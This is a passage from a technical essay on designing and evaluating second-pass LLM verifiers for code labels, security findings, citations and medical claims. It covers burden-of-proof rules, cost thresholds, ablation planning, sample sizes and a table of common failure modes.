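Suppose a requirement starts at 0.5 and the verifier assigns 0.8 to satisfied, 0.1 to violated and 0.1 to unknown. With evidence, the weight is about 0.38 and the score rises to 0.69. Without evidence, the weight is zero, so the score stays at 0.5 whatever the verdict or the verifier's confidence. The weak point is that the verifier itself reports whether its judgment rests on evidence. A program that checks the citation would make that report more reliable.

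Tomihari and Ichikawa also protect the original choice to some extent. If no repaired answer passes the basic checks, the initial winner stands. Otherwise it is compared with the repairs on equal terms, so the burden of proof is weaker than in the fact-checking hearing. Across 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the method beat selection from the original answers in nine, tied in four and did worse in three. These results are for the whole method, so they don't show how much the zero weight contributed.

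The treatment of "unknown" can change a verifier's apparent performance more than a change of model would. The tool from *HALLMARK* left 154 of 1,119 citations undecided, and the study scored it in three ways:

| Treatment of undecided citations | Bad citations flagged | Genuine citations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 99.2% | 5.6% |
| Treat them as genuine | 82.0% | 5.1% |
| Treat them as bad | 98.7% | 14.0% |

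The first row overstates the tool's performance because it leaves out the cases the tool could not decide, so a developer who reports it should also report how many were left out. The choice between the other two rows depends on the overturn rule. Treating undecided citations as bad catches 16.7 percentage points more of the bad ones and flags 8.9 points more of the genuine ones, a ratio of only 1.9. In the benchmark, where more than half of the citations are bad, that is worthwhile if the two kinds of error are equally harmful. But among 1,000 citations of which 20 are bad, it would catch about three more bad ones and wrongly flag about 87 more genuine ones.

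Sending undecided cases to a further check avoids guessing. In one version, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger passed them to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had access to lookups, and flagged any that the model still could not resolve. The combination flagged 99.0% of bad citations and 3.7% of genuine ones. Only about a fifth of the citations reached the model, so its tendency to flag too many did less harm. The result is again an upper bound because it depends on the tool developed with the benchmark.

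Which cases to send for review depends on the resources a review uses. Let r be those resources, measured against the gain from one good overturn, and let L be the harm from one bad overturn on the same scale. Assume for simplicity that the reviewer is always right. If the first verdict has a probability q of being wrong, review gains q − r on average. Review is therefore better than upholding the verdict when q is above r, and better than overturning it when q is below 1 − r/L. At L = 3 and r = 0.2, the system should uphold the verdict when q is below 20%, overturn it when q is above 93%, and send everything in between for review. Without a reviewer, the single threshold would be 75%. Reviewer mistakes or a long queue would narrow the middle range.

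### Which verdict should stand

The burden of proof should fall on the second pass when the first pass is usually right, the second pass has no important new evidence, and wrongly overturning a verdict would do serious harm. The code labels meet these conditions if developers act on them directly. The second pass then has to produce a failing input, a contradicting record or some other evidence that a program can check, and the first label stands if it can't. An "unknown" from the second pass leaves the label unchanged, though it may be worth recording in case several later checks also return "unknown".

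Favoring rejection makes more sense before an action that is hard to undo, such as deleting a database or sending a payment, because a wrong "safe" verdict then does much more harm than a needless delay. In the earlier example, "sound" labels were right 77% of the time. Suppose that a missed defect does ten times as much harm as holding back a sound change. L is then 0.1 for overturning "sound", and the required ratio is about 0.33. A verifier that rejected everything would have a ratio of 1, which is above that threshold, so holding every change would do less harm than trusting the first pass. When L·p/(1−p) is below 1, the first verdict is too unreliable to act on alone, and the change should go ahead only if some check provides positive evidence that it is sound.

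A check that rejects by default needs a standard for approval that can realistically be met. For a payment, the system might require a matching invoice, an approved recipient and a balance check, each from a named record. Requiring proof that nothing could go wrong would block every payment, because no finite set of records could prove that. If a record is missing, the system should hold the payment and request the record, since a final rejection would treat missing evidence as proof of a fault.

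Some cases should get a fresh judgment with no presumption for either side, most clearly when the first pass had no access to the deciding evidence. In the billing example, half of the "sound" labels given without the migration log were wrong, so there was no reason to defer to them. The same applies if the first pass answered a different question, received a damaged file or is no better than chance on that type of case. In these cases, a new call should receive the task, the artifact and all the evidence, without the earlier verdict.

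A fresh judgment from a new model call is also reasonable when the two passes reach opposite verdicts and a program has confirmed the evidence for each. In that case, the only reason to favor the first verdict would be that it came first. If the new call can't resolve the conflict, the system holds the action or asks a person, depending on the consequences of each.

The system should choose the default using facts available before the second pass answers, such as the type of action, the first pass's measured accuracy and whether the first pass had the deciding record in its input. If the verifier could choose the default after reaching its verdict, it could avoid the burden of proof by calling for a fresh judgment whenever its evidence fell short.

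## Building and testing a complete second pass

A second pass is best designed in this order: find the first-pass errors that matter, look for evidence that would expose them, decide what to hide from the verifier, write the question, set the burden of proof, and test the result. The search for evidence comes before the question and the burden of proof because neither works if it relies on evidence that doesn't exist or that the verifier can't get.

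Suppose a developer reads the 150 wrong labels among the 1,000 code changes and sorts them by what would have exposed each mistake. A record outside the code, such as the migration log, would have exposed 60 of them, a test run 50, and a closer reading of the task 30. Nothing available would have exposed the last 10, so a person has to check such changes or the company has to start keeping a better record. The developer should also weigh the harm each mistake could do, because a few wrong charges to customers can matter more than dozens of faults in a settings page.

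Choosing the evidence comes before deciding what to hide, because the same source often contains both. The first pass's test log may contain the program's output, which the verifier needs, and a comment that the output looks fine, which it doesn't. The question then determines what the verifier does with the evidence. For the billing change, the verifier could be asked to find a price in the database at which the customer would pay the wrong amount. The burden of proof follows from the question, so the label changes only if a program runs the code with that price and gets the wrong charge.

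A developer who started with the prompt might have written "look harder for bugs", which would not help find the 60 errors that only an outside record can expose.

### How the choices interact

An adversarial question makes a verifier produce more objections, both good and bad, so it needs a stricter evidence requirement than a neutral question does. Suppose the developer tries two questions and two burdens on the 1,000 labels, with these results (L is the harm of a bad overturn relative to the gain from a good one):

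| Question | What an overturn requires | Labels fixed | Labels broken | Net gain at L = 1 | Net gain at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the change sound? | The verifier's word | 36 | 17 | 19 | −15 |
| Try to refute the label | The verifier's word | 90 | 102 | −12 | −216 |
| Is the change sound? | Evidence a program can check | 18 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| Try to refute the label | Evidence a program can check | 60 | 8 | 52 | 36 |

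In this invented example, the refutation question makes results worse under the loose burden of proof, where the verifier's word is enough, and improves them a good deal under the strict burden, where it isn't. A developer who tested the refutation question only under the loose burden would reject it, and one who tested the strict burden only with the neutral question would see little reason to adopt that burden.

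The verifier can try to refute a "sound" label without seeing it, because a program can read the label and choose a fault-finding prompt. To refute a "defective" label, the verifier must be told which fault the first pass alleged, but the prompt can state that fault in one sentence and leave out the argument for it.

Hiding information from the verifier can also remove the evidence it needs to meet the burden of proof. *The Model Proposes, the Code Disposes* (Moutesidis, 2026) studies an agent that attacks deliberately vulnerable practice applications and reports the security holes it finds. A model verifier reviews each finding and must support certain decisions with an exact quotation. In one run, the agent took over another user's account, but a privacy filter masked the line that identified the user. The verifier couldn't quote that line, so it rejected a correct finding. The filter and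 the quotation rule each worked as intended, and only a test of the whole system would have revealed the conflict between them.

Moutesidis also ran a rare experiment that separates the model verifier from the fixed rules that decide how its verdicts take effect. The experiment tested all four combinations of verifier on or off and rules on or off, running each five times on each of two applications. The rules alone removed no false findings, while the verifier removed 11 findings without the rules and 18 with them. Adding the rules to the verifier raised the share of false findings caught from 17.5% to 22.6%, but it also raised the share of true findings lost from about 1 in 90 to 5 in 81.

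The study detected no interaction between the verifier and the rules in how many reported findings were true. With only five runs of each version on each application, it could easily have missed one, and on one application nearly every finding was true whatever the version. Another model from the same family as the agent judged which findings were true, and a human check was still pending. The result is a reason to choose the verifier if a developer can include only one part, but it is weak evidence that the parts can be designed separately.

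### Refute-or-Promote

Agarwal (2026), in *Refute-or-Promote*, describes a second pass that uses nearly every design choice at once. Over 31 days, one person directed groups of AI agents that looked for defects in security libraries, compilers and the official text of the C++ programming language. Some agents proposed candidates, each searching a different part of the code, and the candidates then went through four stages:

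| Stage | Reviewers | What they see | What a candidate needs to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One agent argues that the flaw is real and two argue that it isn't | The two opponents see only the claim | A plausible way to exploit the flaw, and no refutation based on the code |
| B | Two argue for and three against | One opponent sees the full analysis, one only the claim, and one, on a stronger model, a selective summary | A favorable joint assessment of both sides |
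| C | A test | The running program | Confirmation by the test, though a strong untested case can move on provisionally |
| D | A critic from another model family | A short summary and the places in the code to start from | No successful refutation |

The process rejected about 135 of roughly 171 security candidates (79%). Two later campaigns used the settled version of the method and rejected 25 of 30 (83%). The surviving candidates and the C++ work produced a combined total of more than 36 results that were accepted, filed or privately reported, including four CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities).

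A kill rate doesn't measure accuracy, since a process that rejected every candidate would score 100%. The outside acceptances are good evidence that many of the survivors were real, but nobody checked how many of the 135 rejected candidates were also real. The breakdown by stage is rough. Stage A killed about 63% of all candidates and Stage B about 42% of the rest, which leaves about one of the 135 kills for the last two stages, yet Agarwal credits the critic from the other model family with about five. The mismatch probably arises because one person assigned the kills to stages afterwards and some campaigns ran in several waves.

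The most serious failure came in an early campaign on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Ten dedicated reviewers, including one running on a stronger model, unanimously endorsed a reported "padding oracle", a flaw that lets an attacker work out the secret contents of messages from a program's responses to altered versions. (Elsewhere in the paper, the endorsement is attributed to all of the campaign's 80 or more agents.) A separate agent in a new conversation then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two that used a wrong key returned identical values, so an attacker would learn nothing from them.

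All the reviewers assumed that a message with valid padding yields the real key. That is true of the original message, but an altered message with valid padding yields a wrong key, which fails a later check just as invalid padding does. More reviewers reading the same code would probably have made the same assumption. Agarwal made the test in Stage C mandatory after this case.

The reviewers were also unanimous about a flaw in lcms2, a color-management library, but this time they wrongly rejected a real flaw. They marked it "do not file" because triggering it seemed to require a 174-megabyte file that no attacker could plausibly deliver. The operator overrode them, and another agent, assigned to search the possible file dimensions, found a 4.8-kilobyte trigger. The flaw became CVE-2026-41254. The reviewers had treated their failure to find a small trigger as proof that none existed, so a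 prompt to disprove findings also needs to set a burden of proof for rejecting them.

A test can mislead as well. In the campaign on wolfSSL, another encryption library, a test seemed to confirm a leak of secret data but had detected a value it had computed itself. A control would expose this kind of mistake. The developer runs the same test on a version of the program that can't have the fault, where it should find nothing.

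No ablation (a comparison that removes one part at a time) shows which part of Refute-or-Promote produced its results. Agarwal contrasts the 80 agents that found no CVEs in the first OpenSSL campaign with about 15 that found two in libfuse, a file-system library. But libfuse may have had more flaws to find, and the method and the operator's skill changed between campaigns. Agarwal also cites Song's early result in favor of fresh sessions, which Song's fuller analysis did not support. The OpenSSL case does show that one test can correct an error that many reviewers share, but not how often this happens.

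Other systems are compared with versions that have no verifier. In *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (2026), DeepSeek models wrongly flagged 119 of 130 harmless code samples, and adding an adversarial verifier from the Qwen family cut this to 78. The paper attributes the improvement to the change of model family, but the comparison did not include an adversarial DeepSeek verifier, which might have done as well.

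*An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) tested a system that looks for flaws in programs that manage cryptocurrency. With Claude Haiku 4.5, removing the system's verifier raised the false-positive rate from 49% to 86%. Without the verifier, the system also detected more real flaws on every model tested, so the verifier had been rejecting some true findings as well as false ones.

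### What developers say about their own products

AI companies now sell second passes of this sort. Anthropic's *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026) introduces a security scanner in which the company's model, Claude, re-examines each finding and tries to prove or disprove it. A person must approve every fix. On the page for its later product, *Claude Security*, Anthropic promises that every finding "passes adversarial verification" before it reaches a customer's team. The team can also edit the threat description that determines what the scanner flags.

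Several of the products give the second pass new evidence as well as a new question. Help Net Security's *OpenAI joins the race in AI-assisted code security* reports that OpenAI's Codex Security tests suspected flaws in an isolated environment and, if the customer sets this up, against the running system. Anthropic's *Find bugs with ultrareview* says that the company's most thorough code review independently reproduces every finding it reports. GitHub has used language models to sort alerts from conventional security tools. Because those tools aren't language models, the two passes are less likely to share a misreading that comes from training.

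These products let users set the burden of proof. Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation describes agents that each look for one class of problem and a later step that checks their findings against the code's behavior. Customers can add a "verification bar", such as requiring any claim about behavior to cite a file and line. In the version that developers run themselves, low and medium effort report only the findings the model is most confident in, while higher levels cover more and may include doubtful ones. Changing the level lets the user trade false alarms against missed bugs, but the user can't tell from comparing two levels whether d' has changed.

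Published error rates are scarce. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that during the beta test, false-positive rates fell by more than 50%, findings with exaggerated severity fell by more than 90%, and noise fell by 84% in one case. These figures compare the whole product with an earlier version, so they can't show what the validation step contributed. They also don't show how many real flaws that step rejects. Neither the scanner announcement nor the ultrareview documentation gives error rates. The documents are evidence of which designs developers consider worth paying for, but they don't answer the question that Refute-or-Promote leaves open.

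### An ablation on the 1,000 changes

A developer could answer that question with an experiment that varies three things, each with two settings. The verifier gets either the first pass's question or a request to refute, and either the original text alone or the text with the relevant records and test tools. An overturn requires either the verifier's judgment alone or evidence that a program can check. The eight combinations are a plain repeat of the first pass, each change alone, each pair of changes, and all three together. Every call runs in a new conversation without the first pass's label or reasoning, so that deference doesn't affect the comparison.

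The experiment needs only four sets of model calls if every prompt asks, in the same format, for a provisional label and then any supporting evidence. The developer can save the answers and have a program apply both burdens of proof to them, so the burden cannot change what the verifier looks for. A developer who plans to state the burden in the prompt should run those versions separately, because the wording may change how strict the model is.

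All versions should use the same amount of computation per change. If a call with records and test runs uses three times as much as a plain repeat, the plain version should get three calls and a vote. Otherwise, any improvement could come from the extra computation rather than better evidence. The developer should use a separate set of changes to choose the voting rule, since a rule under which one objection in three is enough is much stricter than one that requires all three.

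Two further versions would test likely alternative explanations for the results. In one, the verifier gets an irrelevant record of the same length, which shows whether extra text alone makes it reject more often. In the other, a different model gets the plain question and the original text, which helps show whether a gain from a system like Refute-or-Promote comes from changing the model or changing the question.

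For each version, the developer should report good and bad overturns separately for "sound" and "defective" labels, along with the number of undecided cases and the cost. To tell strictness, capability and independence apart, the developer should use the provisional labels, before the burden applies, to calculate c, φ (the error correlation), and d' for both missed and caught errors. It is then useful to recalculate d' after the burden applies, because d' rises if the burden blocks mostly bad objections but not if it blocks good and bad ones alike.

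An early pilot in Moutesidis shows that chance can look like a real difference between versions. The pilot compared five versions with three runs each, and in one pair, every run of the full system beat every run of the version without a verifier. With three runs each, two equally good versions will separate this cleanly, in either direction, one time in ten. Five versions form ten pairs, so chance alone would produce one such result on average. Eight versions form 28 pairs, so chance would produce about three. The developer should choose two or three main comparisons and write them down before the first run.

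The grader in the same pilot received only one of the two fields that could hold a finding's proof, so it marked some well-supported findings as false. As a result, the full system briefly looked like the worst of the five. Running the grader on some findings with known answers would probably have caught the error.

### How many labelled errors are enough

The number of first-pass errors limits the experiment more than the number of changes does. Suppose the developer tests both versions on the same changes, and the versions disagree on about a third of the errors. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 45% in the share of errors corrected, the developer would need about 120 errors. Detecting a rise of 10 points would take about 230.

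Detecting an interaction requires more errors. If the refutation question added 10 points with the original text and 25 points with the records, the interaction would be 15 points, and detecting it would take about 240 errors. The 150 errors in the 1,000 changes are therefore enough to test whether each modification to the second pass makes a large difference, but probably not whether the effect of one modification depends on another. Choosing the voting rules takes another 60 or so errors, so the full experiment needs about 300, which means labelling about 2,000 changes at an error rate of 15%.

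The test sample also needs many right labels, because bad overturns are rare and each can outweigh several fixes. In the earlier example, a strict bar fixed about 52 labels and broke 13 of the 850 right ones. The 95% confidence interval for that break rate runs from 0.9% to 2.6%, or from 8 to 22 labels. Across that interval, the net result at L = 3 ranges from a gain of 28 to a loss of 14. With only 100 right labels in the sample, breaking none would still be compatible with a true break rate of 3%, or about 25 of the 850.

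This limit affected Moutesidis. The plan required the full system to keep at least 90% of true findings, with 95% confidence. The system kept 76 of 81, or 93.8%, but failed because the lower confidence bound was 87.5%. At the same rate of loss, the test would have needed about 180 true findings for the system to pass.

### Sampling the items that passed

In the experiment every change has a known answer, but in daily use people tend to look only at what the verifier flags. For example, Anthropic puts thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on each comment its code review posts, and uses the ratings to tune the reviewer. A bug that the reviewer missed, or that the verification step wrongly dropped, gets no comment, so it gets no rating. A team that relied on ratings alone could tune its reviewer to post fewer and fewer comments without learning that the reviewer was missing more bugs.

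In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about heart disease. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked each claim in the answers against passages from European treatment guidelines, and GPT-5.4 rewrote the claims that GPT-4.1-mini flagged. The study tested four ways of retrieving the passages, with three runs of each, and produced 1,920 final answers.

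The researchers checked all 606 claims that the verifier flagged in its first round. Of these, 284 were real errors, and the share ranged from 44.7% to 50.6% across the four retrieval methods. The verifier was wrong about another 235, and the rest followed a different source or an older guideline. When GPT-5.4 judged the same claims from the same passages, it repeated 113 of those 235 mistakes, so agreement between the two models was poor evidence that a flag was right.

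The final answers still contained 49 real errors that the verifier was flagging. Rewriting had introduced 17 of them, in some cases by changing a correct claim that the verifier had wrongly rejected.

These results don't measure how many wrong claims the verifier accepted, so a doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts and found five errors. One gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. The sample deliberately included all 11 claims from a larger sample that GPT-5.4 disputed, and three of those were wrong, compared with two of the other 89. After adjusting for this selection, Masimov and colleagues estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a confidence interval from 0.7% to 6.7%.

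The verifier accepted 14,274 claims, so an estimated miss rate of 3.2% implies about 452 missed errors, compared with the 284 it caught. On these figures it caught 39% of the errors, although the interval allows anything from about 23% to 75%. The study's headline result, that 1.7% of final answers contained a real error, counts only errors the verifier was still flagging at the end. The missed errors come to about one for every four answers, and most of them probably stayed in the final answers, because the system rewrote only the claims the verifier flagged.

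For the code changes, a developer can have someone check a random sample of the labels that the second pass upheld, and a larger share of those that another check disputes. In the cardiology study, disputed claims were wrong about 12 times as often as the others. That ratio rests on only five errors, but it suggests that checking disputes is a good use of a reviewer's time. Disputed cases need a lower weight in the estimated miss rate because they are overrepresented in the sample. Finding no errors in a random sample of 300 labels would suggest a miss rate below about 1%. The reviewer shouldn't see either pass's verdict, because they may defer to it, which is the problem the review is meant to detect.

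Most failures of a second pass show up in the overturn counts, the saved objections or the sample of upheld labels:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The second pass almost never disagrees with the first | It sees the first label or reasoning, or works from the same text | Start a new conversation without them, and add a source the first pass lacked |
| Good and bad overturns both rise, and d' stays the same | The new question only made the verifier stricter | Require evidence that a program can check, or go back to the old question |
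| The verifier catches planted faults but misses real ones | The planted faults are unlike the first pass's mistakes | Build the test set from the first pass's own errors |
| Extra runs stop finding new errors | The runs share a blind spot | Change the evidence or the question instead of adding runs |
| Reviewers agree unanimously and a test proves them wrong | They share an assumption | Write the assumption down and test it on the running program |
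| A test confirms a fault that isn't there | The test measures its own output or relies on files the agent made | Run it on a version that can't have the fault, and work from original files |
| The verifier dismisses a real fault because it found no way to trigger it | It treats a failed search as proof | Have a separate call search for a trigger, and dismiss the fault only on positive evidence |
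| The system blocks objections that later prove right | A filter, a lost field or a rigid format removed the evidence | Trace a sample of blocked objections from the source to the final rule |
| Many cases end as "unknown" | A record is missing or a lookup failed | Supply the record, and separate "not found" from "lookup failed" |
| Strictness drifts over a long queue | Earlier items in the conversation affect later ones | Give each item its own conversation |
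| Results get worse after a model upgrade | The first pass now makes different errors, or the verifier's strictness changed | Measure both passes again on new errors |
| Complaints about false alarms fall, but users still find bugs | People check only the flagged items | Check a random sample of accepted items every month |
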